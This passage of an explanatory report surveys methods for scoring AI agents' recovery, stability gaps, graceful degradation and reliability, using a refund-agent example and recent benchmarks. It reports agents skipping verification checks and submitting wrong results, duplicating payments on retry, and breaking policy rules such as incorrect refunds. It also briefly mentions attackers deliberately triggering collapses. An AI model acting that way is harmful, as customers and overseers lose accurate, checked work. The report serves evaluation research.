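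Noise made it hard to tell when a system had recovered. Suppose the shop counts the agent as recovered once it gets eight requests right in a block of ten. An agent stuck at 60% accuracy will reach that score in about one block in six, and has a 60% chance of reaching it at least once in five blocks. Fitting a slope to recovery times compounds such errors. Baker and colleagues knew of a statistical test that might have helped, but it needed too much computing power.

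They also couldn't decide what level of performance a system should have to regain. Its score just before the drop might reflect a lucky streak, or the system might still have been improving. If the change is permanent, even a perfect system may be unable to return to the old level. The metric also worked only in scenarios that repeated each task many times.

Baker and colleagues hope to reformulate the metric. Meanwhile, they recommend setting a simple pass mark for each environment to establish whether a system has learned the task, and comparing the system with one trained only on that task. That comparison was the most robust of their measures. A tester scoring recovery could likewise fix the target level in advance and require the agent to hold it over a long stretch. The tester should also report the share of runs that never recover alongside the average recovery time for those that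 do.

### The stability gap

The table of scores doesn't show changes within a stage, because the tester fills it in only at the end of each one. The refund agent scored 90% on refunds before it learned about deliveries and 78% afterwards. Its score could have dropped to 10% in between, and the table would look the same.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* that such collapses are common. They tested networks after every training update and saw performance on old tasks drop sharply just after each switch to a new task, then partly recover. They call this the stability gap.

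De Lange and colleagues' main experiments used experience replay, a standard defence against forgetting that mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 types of image in 20 stages and finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. They also recorded the network's lowest accuracy on each earlier task after learning that task, and these minimums averaged 0.5%.

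Part of that difference is lasting forgetting, since accuracy on old tasks was 32.3 points lower at the end than when the network first learned them. An experiment with rotated digits better separates lasting forgetting from temporary drops in accuracy. When De Lange and colleagues made the tasks less alike by increasing the rotation between them from 10 to 80 degrees, the average low point in accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%, but final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points.

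When training switches to a new task, the network already handles the stored examples about as well as it can, so they produce almost no correction to its weights. The new task produces large corrections, which overwrite some of the old skill. Errors on the stored examples then rise and produce larger corrections, so replay preserves old skills partly by helping the network relearn what it has just lost.

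Other methods had the same problem, including GEM, whose collapses on one set of digit tasks were larger than those of plain replay. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when the network keeps all its old data and trains on it alongside the new, so storing more examples doesn't solve the problem. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), researchers have also seen the effect when language models continue their initial training on new text. Phasing the new task in gradually is more promising. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), raising the weight of the new examples step by step substantially reduced the drop.

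The danger of a brief collapse depends on whether anyone is relying on the system at the time. No customer deals with the collapsed version if the shop trains a copy of its agent overnight and tests it before the switch. But if the agent updates itself between customers, some will, and the skill it temporarily loses might be a safeguard, such as never paying the same claim twice. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls the incoming data could trigger a collapse on purpose. A fraudster might send a burst of unusual delivery complaints and then file a false refund claim.

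For a system that learns while in use, a tester should therefore report both the lowest and the final score on each old task. Testing after every update takes a lot of computation, but testing less often can miss the lowest score. In the image experiment, the average low point appeared to be 3.6% when De Lange and colleagues tested only every thousand updates.

### Language-model agents in a stream of tasks

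The networks in these experiments could learn only by changing their weights. A language-model agent can also keep past experience in its context, the text it reads before it acts. It might reread full records of past attempts or keep short notes on what worked. Newer tests give these agents a sequence of related tasks, so what they learn from one can help with the next.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) discusses several of these tests. Evo-Memory (2025) tests agents that keep revising a stored memory. Continual Learning Bench (June 2026) compares each agent with the same model without accumulated experience. In that test, replaying the raw history could beat purpose-built memory systems.

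In November 2026 Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared learning in context with learning in weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a file system, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The model worked through each environment's tasks in five different orders, learning only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. Its score counted only the 16 attempts it made at each task before learning anything from that task.

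For the context route, the researchers replayed records of past attempts and tried four ways of choosing which to keep. The best method kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out. For the weight route, they tried two training methods. GRPO reinforces attempts that scored better than the average of their batch. SDPO trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback.

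| Route | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context (best policy) | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same context policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

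Of the methods used alone, context helped most. Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained 2.2 points, which is small relative to the variation between task orders. But GRPO also raised the average under the other three policies, by up to 6.3 points. With SDPO alone, the model did slightly worse than with no adaptation.

This ranking may not hold elsewhere. The study used one small model, replayed full records rather than notes, and did not give the two training methods equal practice or computing power. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a comparison in which weight updates beat context on a different kind of task, following instructions under adversarial conditions.

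In terms of the table of scores, the gains here are forward transfer, because each score comes from a task the agent has not yet learned. The best context policy gained about 21 points. In the main comparison, the researchers did not measure backward transfer by retesting early tasks at the end of the stream, or test whether the model kept its general abilities. An agent could therefore score high in such a stream and still forget a good deal.

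Agents that rely on context can forget earlier tasks when the context fills up. In the code repository, under a policy that discarded the oldest records first, the context held records from an average of 6.4 of the 21 earlier tasks when the agent reached the last task. Experience from one environment can also reduce performance in another. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved agents between environments, memories from the other three environments improved performance on code but reduced it on the file system.

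The context route had another drawback that bears on safety. Agents with records of past attempts spent less time looking up things they had already learned, but they also skipped checks that the current task needed. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a fix without running any trial queries. In one file-system stream, the last task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people, who owed $29.75 each. One agent that relied on context alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. An agent that had also trained with GRPO got the amount right and read back its requests before submitting. Over 16 attempts, context alone succeeded 10 times, while context combined with GRPO succeeded every time.

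GRPO increased checking in all four environments, though Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that the increase may not be what raised the success rates. Even so, the pattern suggests that a tester who looks only at a rising score may miss a fall in checking. It would be worth counting how often the refund agent looks at the customer's actual order before deciding, and tracking whether that number drops as the agent gains experience.

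In real work, tasks also get interrupted before they are finished. *Switch-SWE* (2026) moves coding agents from one unfinished task to another and then back. Every agent solved fewer tasks than it did without interruption, with an average drop of 11.5 percentage points. This drop resembles the stability gap, but it happens because the agents lose their place in the work, not because their weights change.

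The interruptions also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 5 did best without them, at 53.5%, but GLM-5.3 did best with them, at 43.0%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were one point apart without interruptions and 8.5 points apart when they had to switch. Gemini 3.7 Flash had one of the smaller drops, at 6.5 points, but solved the fewest tasks after switching, at 23.0%.

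## Scoring graceful degradation under faults and overload

The refund agent also has to cope when the payment system stops responding or a product recall triples the number of claims overnight. No rule has changed in these cases and there may be nothing to learn, so the shop mainly needs to know how much worse the agent gets as conditions deteriorate. Engineers call a gradual decline in performance graceful degradation, and it gives staff time to step in, which they may not have if performance collapses all at once.

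### Four meanings of resilience

Engineers who study such failures use "resilience" in different ways. David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, distinguished four meanings in a 2015 article.

| Meaning | What it involves | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | returning to normal after a disruption | the agent clears its backlog a few hours after an outage |
| Robustness | absorbing disturbances that designers planned for | the agent tries again after a timeout and completes the refund |
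| Graceful extensibility | stretching to handle surprises beyond the system's limits | in a recall, the agent takes urgent claims first and asks staff for help |
| Sustained adaptability | staying able to adapt over the long run | the agent and its staff still handle surprises well after years of new products and software |

Rebound resembles recovery, but it doesn't require any change in behaviour.

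Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* concentrates on the third meaning. Every system has limits because its resources are finite, and its owners tend to be overconfident about where those limits are. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it past its limits, while a system with graceful extensibility finds new resources or changes its priorities, as hospital emergency rooms do after a disaster. Graceful extensibility is one of the abilities that can produce the performance curve described as graceful degradation.

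### How automatic correction hides a growing problem

A system can collapse through decompensation, which Woods defines as exhausting the capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming. Automatic correction can make this hard to foresee. For example, as ice builds up on a plane's wings, the autopilot can keep the plane level by moving the controls further and further. The flight seems normal until the autopilot reaches its limit and the crew suddenly have a plane they can barely control.

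Retrying failed requests can hide problems in the same way. Suppose the refund agent's software tries each payment up to three times, and that attempts fail independently of one another.

| Attempts that fail | Payments that eventually succeed | Average attempts per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 97.3% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1.75 |
| 70% | 65.7% | 2.19 |
| 90% | 27.1% | 2.71 |

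When the failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, the share of successful payments drops by less than three percentage points, but the number of attempts rises by a quarter, which is a much clearer warning.

Suppose the payment system can handle at most 1.5 attempts per payment. It reaches that limit when about 37% of attempts fail, though 95% of payments still succeed. Above that failure rate, retries overload the system, so more attempts fail and the software retries even more often.

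Woods calls this condition saturation: current demands have used up a system's room for manoeuvre. He proposes measuring how much room remains and comparing it with what current and upcoming events require. At each fault level, a tester could record the share of available retries, time or memory an agent has used, as well as its success rate.

### Can a list of faults test for surprise?

Once a tester lists a fault, developers can prepare for it. An agent with a separate routine for each of seven error messages could pass a test of all seven and still fail on an eighth. A good score would then show robustness to the listed faults, but not graceful extensibility.

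A tester can partly answer this objection by raising the load until the system fails and studying how it fails, which doesn't require guessing what will overload it in real use. The agent might slow down, set aside less urgent claims, ask for help, or keep issuing refunds with more and more mistakes, and the shop would want to know which.

This method works better for overload than for novelty. Tripling the number of claims shows what the agent does when it runs short of time, but not how it would react to a new kind of fraud. Woods reports that some operators of large computer systems welcome small failures, even during important periods. They expect the next failure to look quite different, but dealing with small ones develops general skills, such as spotting anomalies and deciding which functions to protect. His evidence comes from human organisations, and an AI agent might not learn such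 general skills from a failure.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a tester runs two systems at five rising fault levels and records their success rates.

| Fault level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 85% | 78% | 70% | 60% | 76.6% |
| System B | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0% | 76.6% |

The average makes the two look equal, so a tester needs other measures to tell them apart.

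| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall between neighbouring levels | 10 points | 95 points |
| Worst level | 60% | 0% |
| Highest fault level with at least 75% success | 3 | 4 |

The first two measures favour A and the third favours B. If level 5 never happens, or if the operator can reliably switch the system off before it does, B is clearly better, averaging 95.75% over the first four levels against A's 80.75%. But the operator gets almost no warning with B, because its success rate drops by only one point before it collapses, while A's drops grow steadily from 5 points to 10.

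The largest fall depends on how far apart the tester sets the levels. If the tester adds a level halfway between 4 and 5, and B scores 50% there, B's largest fall shrinks from 95 points to 50 even though the system hasn't changed. Testers should therefore state how much the fault rate rises at each step, and add levels where the curve is steepest.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give a stricter version of the worst level, which they take from earlier work:

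$$\text{WorstSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{m}\, s_{i,m}$$

Here $s_{i,m}$ is 1 if the system succeeds at task *i* under condition *m* and 0 if it fails, so a task counts only if the system succeeds under every condition. B scores 0. A scores at most 60%, and less if it fails different tasks at different levels.

An agent can also score badly on this measure through bad luck. One that succeeds 90% of the time under every condition would pass all five only 59% of the time, and adding conditions would lower its score further. Running each task several times under each condition would help a tester tell weakness from bad luck.

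### Twelve reliability metrics

The broadest set of measurements comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, divided them into twelve metrics, and tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests, including refunds. The study kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

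| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | outcomes often differ between runs, and newer models are only slightly better |
| Robustness | accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request | near the maximum for tools and formats, but uneven for rephrasing |
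| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | confidence now matches average success better, but often doesn't show which tasks will fail |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | recent leading models break fewer rules, and serious violations are rare |

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

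The three robustness metrics share one formula:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the disturbance}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. To test tool faults, Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit error. To test format changes, they altered details such as date formats and field names. Most models scored close to 1 on both tests.

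Rephrased requests caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Most leading models handled these well on τ-bench, but several lost much of their accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few sensible actions however the customer words it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different search.

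Another possible explanation is that some rephrasings changed the question. Rabanser and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to keep all the original information, but the only filtering they describe removes stray formatting and very short outputs. GAIA requires an exact answer, so losing one detail could make a correct answer impossible.

### Why they kept safety out of the average

Another language model read the records of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of violations into one score:

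$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

Severity is 0.25 for low harm, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is reported separately because averaging it with the others could hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.75 on each of the other three dimensions and does high harm in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average from 0.75 to 0.81.

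The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as the one that does serious harm in 1% of tasks. A shop would much prefer the agent with minor violations, so a tester should also report the number of serious violations.

None of these metrics measures whether violations become more common when tools fail. The robustness ratio compares accuracy with and without faults, but no metric compares safety that way. An agent that skips identity checks whenever the customer database is slow could therefore score well on robustness and lose little on safety.

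### Reading the near-perfect fault scores

The robustness ratio is an agent's accuracy under faults divided by its accuracy without them, so it doesn't show how accurate the agent is. An agent that gets 10% of tasks right with or without faults scores a perfect 1. Another that falls from 95% to 80% scores 0.84, although it is eight times as accurate during the faults. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably wanted measures that were independent of accuracy, but readers therefore need to see the accuracy figures too.

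The ratio also doesn't measure recovery time. An agent that gets past a timeout on its second attempt and one that needs forty attempts both count as successful if they finish the task.

The near-perfect fault scores may also be weaker evidence about the agents than they seem. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. These retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the injected faults would reach the agent. That is about 2% of all calls. If the experiments ran this way, an agent making 20 calls would have about a 35% chance of seeing at least one fault. If faults reached it on 20% of calls, the chance would be 99%.

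Automatic correction would then have hidden most of the disturbance from the agents being tested. A tester can check for this by counting the errors that appear in each agent's record.

Rabanser and colleagues describe robustness as a question of whether a system "degrades gracefully or fails abruptly", but they tested tool faults at only one rate, which can't show how performance changes as faults become more frequent. If systems A and B were tested only at levels 1 and 4, A would score 0.78 and B would score 0.99.

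### When retrying does harm

Rabanser and colleagues give retrying as an example of how a robust agent handles a tool error. But an error message doesn't always mean the action failed. Suppose a payment system sends a customer $50, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, so the customer receives $100.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a lost confirmation in 12 office workflows, including subscription renewals and wire transfers. It ran each workflow in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost, and kept everything else the same. It measured recovery only in pairs where the normal run had succeeded, so that an agent couldn't fail the recovery test just because the task was too hard for it. A run counted as a recovery only if it carried out every required action exactly once.

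Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the pairs that counted. With simple retrying, 53.3% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate action.

Rabanser and colleagues' ratio would also be 0.47 here, because no workflow that failed in the normal run succeeded in the faulty one. This score is therefore lower than their near-perfect ones because of the kind of fault, and perhaps the weaker models, not because of a stricter formula. Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal success and recovery for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

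In workflows that the models could normally complete, retrying caused no duplicates if the connection failed before the action took effect. If it failed afterwards, the result depended on the receiving system. In the five workflows with no protection against repeats, simple retrying duplicated the action in all 400 runs.

A standard remedy is to give each request a unique key so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Keys led to full recovery every time in the three workflows whose systems supported them. Across all 12 workflows, they raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%, though the uncertainty range for the gain ran from zero to 24 percentage points.

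The results therefore depend heavily on the software around the agent. The retries also followed a fixed procedure, so they don't show whether a capable model would have checked the customer's account before paying again.

### Starting from someone else's mistake

An agent can also cause its own trouble. Several tests measure how it copes by starting it in a situation where something has already gone wrong. They don't wait for the agent to make a mistake, because good agents make few and different agents make different ones.

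*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, describes an early test of how well models recover from another model's failures. Letta had GPT-4o mini, a weak model, attempt programming and system tasks in a computer terminal, then asked five stronger models to take over the failed attempts. They averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark, where they started clean. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to third in the ranking, while GPT-5 rose to first despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start.

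Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks. Keeping only the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed removes the easiest ones, so the models would probably have scored below 26.3% on the rest even from a clean start. A comparison within the test avoids this problem. Models did worse when given a summary of the failed attempt than when shown only the state it had left behind, and worst when given the full record. Letta concludes that the record of earlier errors misleads the models.

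In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a mistake from the effect of taking over from another agent. They recorded agents using apps on an Android phone, found the first mistake in each recording, and restarted other agents from just before and just after it. The table shows success rates for some of the systems on the larger of their two sets, which has 312 cases.

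| System | Clean start | Just before the mistake | Just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| FinalRun | 68.3% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |

FinalRun lost 25 points when it took over another agent's unfinished work before anything had gone wrong, and only 4 more after a mistake. GUI-Owl-7B lost a further 13 points after the mistake. Gemini Flash 3.8 lost nothing in either case. Gemini Flash 3.8 scored almost 10 points below FinalRun from a clean start, but 22 points above it after a mistake.

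The MobileRun and FinalRun harnesses both use Gemini Flash 3.0, so their different results after a mistake come from the software that helps the model check its progress and plan again. Asking a model to reason at length before each action didn't reliably help. On the smaller set of 80 cases, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success after a mistake from 27.5% to 45% but cut Gemini Flash 3.0's from 41.3% to 27.5%. Lim and colleagues suggest that long reasoning helps only models trained to reason while operating apps.

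Some researchers define recovery more narrowly, as undoing the damage. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by agents that operate a desktop computer, pushed each run off course partway through, and let the agent continue. To test whether the agent had restored the earlier state, they replayed the remaining original actions and checked whether the task still succeeded. This can catch hidden damage, such as an altered settings file, that a screenshot would miss.

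The agents rarely restored the earlier state unless told to. Explicit instructions raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. But an agent also fails this test if it finishes the task another way, so a low score doesn't mean the agent is stuck. Bang and colleagues also tested an added recovery step on full tasks, and conclude that good recovery helps but bad recovery can make things worse. The evidence for this is thin, because the four models' scores changed by only −3.3 to +2.8 points. Each model was run just twice, and scores varied by a similar amount between runs.

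A recovery test can also be too hard to measure recovery well. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 of Recovery-Bench's failed attempts to three GPT-5.6 models and compared retrying, checking the work and handing over to another agent. When they used one trial of each to pick the best response, that response later succeeded between 1.4% and 8.3% of the time, depending on the model. However, in 487 of the 864 runs the model did not follow the required format, so those runs are weak evidence about its ability to fix mistakes.

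Xu and colleagues also show how such failures can look like a stable result. For the weakest model, two rounds of testing agreed on the best response 85% of the time, but only because all three responses had failed in both rounds and tied at zero. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent outcomes has the same problem, since an agent that fails every time gets the highest score. Testers should always report how often recovery succeeded alongside any measure of ranking or consistency.

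Few of these tests measure how long recovery takes. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests AI agents that control robots, reports the percentage of failed actions that the agent makes up for within 10 further actions and by the end of the run. On the StationeryBench benchmark, the figures were 31% and 32%, so an agent that hadn't recovered within 10 actions almost never did. On the Astranomy benchmark, they were 25% and 63%. A test that stopped after 10 actions would have shown a higher recovery rate on StationeryBench, even though the agent eventually made up for about twice the share of failures on Astranomy.

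### When holding up is a bad sign

All these measures assume that stable performance under stress is good, but *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where it isn't. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, multiple-choice medical questions with images such as X-rays, then removed or changed parts of the questions.

Gu and colleagues chose 175 questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. The robustness ratio would credit it with keeping more than half of its performance, even though it had no legitimate way to know the answers without the images. It was probably relying on patterns in the options or on questions it had seen in training. When they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without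 images fell to 20%.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a different answer. A model that reads the image should change its answer, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Even so, a test that only checks whether answers stay the same would rate an agent as perfectly stable if it kept giving the old answer after the evidence changed.

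A tester therefore has to decide what a good system should do under each disturbance. If a tool is slow, the system should still finish the task. If essential information is missing, it should stop and report the problem, as a driverless car should pull over when it can't detect the road.

Accuracy scores count a refusal the same as a wrong answer. GPT-4o got only 3.4% of the 175 questions right without images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. GPT-5's accuracy was 34 points higher. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses one point. If GPT-5 answered every question, it would score about −25 points per 100 questions. If GPT-4o was right 20% of the time when it did answer, it answered about 17 questions in every 100 and would score about −10. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o leads by about 15 points, and its lead grows as the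 penalty for a wrong answer increases.

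## Checking that the score is not competence under another name

A system can get a good adaptivity score because it adapts well or because it was more capable from the start. On SAIL-ON's NRP metric, for example, an agent that never recovered scored higher than one that recovered completely. An adaptivity score that only duplicates a competence score is not worth collecting, so testers need ways to separate adaptivity from competence.

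### Points lost or share kept

Suppose system X falls from 90% to 60% after a rule change, and system Y falls from 50% to 30%. Y held up better if we compare points lost (20 versus 30), but X held up better if we compare the share of the original score each system kept (67% versus 60%).

| Measure | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 30 | 20 | Y |
| Share of the old level kept | 67% | 60% | X |
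| Growth in the error rate | 4 times | 1.4 times | Y |
| Share of the lead over guessing kept, if guessing scores 25% | 54% | 20% | X |

Each measure is useful for a different purpose. A shop can use points lost to estimate how many extra wrong decisions to expect, which is 300 per thousand requests with X and 200 with Y. But X still makes fewer mistakes in total after the change, 400 against Y's 700. The last row shows that Y has become little better than guessing, which is not clear from the plain share kept. The measure in the last row is unstable for weak systems, though. A system that starts at 27% has only two points to lose before it reaches chance, so one point of noise changes its result by half.

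An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can choose one that favors a particular system. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the measure beforehand and publishing every system's performance level before and after the change. If two reasonable measures rank two systems differently, the test hasn't shown that either system adapts better.

### Starting level

All four measures use the starting score, so differences in competence affect them. A strong system can lose more points than a weak one, and a system near chance can lose almost none. The simplest control is to compare systems with similar starting scores.

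If there are too few of those, a tester can estimate what systems at each starting level usually score after the change. Suppose the results of 20 systems fit this line:

$$\text{expected score after} = 0.8 \times \text{score before} - 10$$

The predicted score is then 62% for X, which gets 60%, and 30% for Y, which gets 30%. Both results are close to what the systems' starting levels predict, so the disagreement between points lost and share kept was over a very small difference.

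Luck can also distort the measured drop. A system whose true score is 80% might score 88% in a short test before the change, which would add eight points to its apparent drop. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of runs to match systems by starting level and a separate set to calculate the drop.

### Earlier exposure

A system may do well under the new rules because its training included something similar. A tester can check for this by starting some copies directly under the new rules.

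The refund agent in the first example fell from 80% to 40% when the policy changed, then climbed to 72% over 30 requests. If a fresh copy that never worked under the old policy scores 72% from the start, the model already had the knowledge it needed, and the original agent spent those 30 requests unlearning the old policy. If the fresh copy also starts at 40% and needs 30 requests to reach 72%, the original agent learned no faster than the copy did.

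It also helps to reverse the order for half the copies, so that they learn the new policy first. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty between the two policies could look like a failure to adapt.

### Human effort

People can do some of a system's adapting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* describes a typical case, in which a deployed model's performance drifts until an engineer notices, adjusts the data processing and retrains the model. From outside, the system seems to have run by itself, and the engineer's work would look like the system's own recovery on a performance curve.

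The monograph calls the hours that people spend choosing a system's settings the "hyperparameter tax". Benchmark results usually leave it out because they show performance after tuning. The tax also grows as a task gets further from the ones for which developers worked out good default settings. To take account of it, the monograph proposes an adaptivity index:

$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right) \times \rho$$

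Here *h* is the average number of settings a person must choose for each task, and $h_{\max}$ is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand. The last term, ρ, is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. Suppose the specialist needs 50 settings. A system that needs 5 and performs 90% as well scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. One that needs 25 and matches the specialist scores 0.5.

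The index is a useful reminder to count human work, but it is a poor measure of adaptivity. It counts a prompt that took a week to write as one setting. Developers can also lower the count by hard-coding values they chose, as the monograph concedes. A fixed system with no settings that performs 90% as well as the specialist would score 0.9, even though the monograph's definition requires a system to reconfigure itself for each task.

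A more practical control is to give every team the same number of hours for tuning, freeze the configuration before the change, and log anything a person does during the run. The frozen configuration has to include the harness, which can affect a score as much as the choice of model.

### Computing power during the test

Suppose a system ignores all feedback after a rule change and keeps generating new answers, each with a 20% chance of being right. If it can submit ten answers, at least one will be right 89% of the time. Its score would look like that of a system that had worked out the new rule.

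A tester should give every system, including the baseline agent, the same limits on attempts, text generated and tool use, both before and after the change. If the baseline agent catches up when it gets more attempts, the other system's advantage came from its extra attempts.

### The task-change experiment

Psychologists met this problem first, because people who cope well with change might simply be more intelligent. In a task-change experiment, people practise a task and the experimenter changes its rules partway through without warning. One early example, *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, had 73 students make decisions on 75 problems in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules for a correct decision changed after problems 25 and 50. Cognitive ability predicted performance before the changes and predicted it more strongly afterwards.

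That looks like evidence that adaptability is largely intelligence. But a person's performance after a change depends both on how much they lose at once and on how fast they relearn. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, separated the two with a statistical model. In simplified form:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D + b_3 s$$

Here *t* counts blocks of practice, starting at 0. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and *s* counts blocks under the new rules, with the first as 0. The coefficient $b_0$ is the starting level, and $b_1$ is the rate of learning. $b_2$ is the immediate loss, which Lang and Bliese call transition adaptation, and $b_3$ is the change in the rate of learning, which they call reacquisition adaptation.

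Suppose the refund agent gets these scores in eight blocks of requests, with a policy change after the fourth.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 45% | 51% | 57% | 63% |

The agent was improving by 5 points a block, so without the change it would have reached 85% in block 5. Its immediate loss is therefore 40 points, although the scores on either side of the change differ by only 35. It then improves by 6 points a block, 1 more than before, so $b_3$ is 1. A tester could also report the new rate, as long as they make clear which figure it is.

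Lang and Bliese found that people with higher general mental ability lost more performance immediately after the task changed. They found no evidence that ability was related to relearning, but that doesn't show the two are unrelated. Abler people may have lost more because they had learned the old task better and so had more to lose. If AI systems behave the same way, a shop that picks the agent with the smallest drop may be picking a less capable one.

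These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier study's. A more able person's performance can drop more than other people's and still be better than theirs, but that doesn't explain why the effect of ability grew after the rules changed. The tasks and measures differed, and the question remained open. Howe (2019), in *General Mental Ability and Goal Type*, notes that ability reliably helps with ordinary tasks but may not help in the same way with changing ones, and considers "choking", or performing worse than expected, as an explanation.

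A later experiment, reported in *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, suggests that the two kinds of adaptation have different causes. The experimenters varied how they communicated a change in the task. When the task changed, the comparison group's error score rose by 1.56, while another group's rose by only about 1.06. The groups did not clearly differ in relearning. A tester can use this design by announcing the change to only some copies of an agent.

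### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists also compare a test with other tests to check whether it measures what its name suggests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different traits agree less. To have both, an adaptivity test should rank systems much as other adaptivity tests do, and differently from competence tests.

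Agreement between two adaptivity tests doesn't show that they measure adaptivity, because competence could be driving both scores. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.85 with a competence score. Competence alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which leaves nothing for adaptivity to explain. If each test correlated at only 0.5 with competence, competence would account for just 0.25 of the 0.70, and the correlation between the tests among equally competent systems would be 0.6.

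Adaptivity might also turn out to be several unrelated traits. People's abilities share more variation at any one time than changes in those abilities do. Across the four studies in *Beyond Structure and Change*, a single general factor explained between 35% and 67% of the variation in people's abilities at one time. The clearest common factor in changes over a year explained 41% of the variation in those changes, and another study's explained 22%. In a third study, scores for change in one year were essentially unrelated to scores for the next. These results concern growing up, which is very different from reacting to a new refund policy, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent that recovers well from one change will recover well from another.

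Different measures of one trait can disagree too. *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance* analyses people's ratings of their own adaptability separately from their results in a change task. Likewise, a model's statement that it has adjusted to a new rule doesn't count as a second test of its adaptivity.

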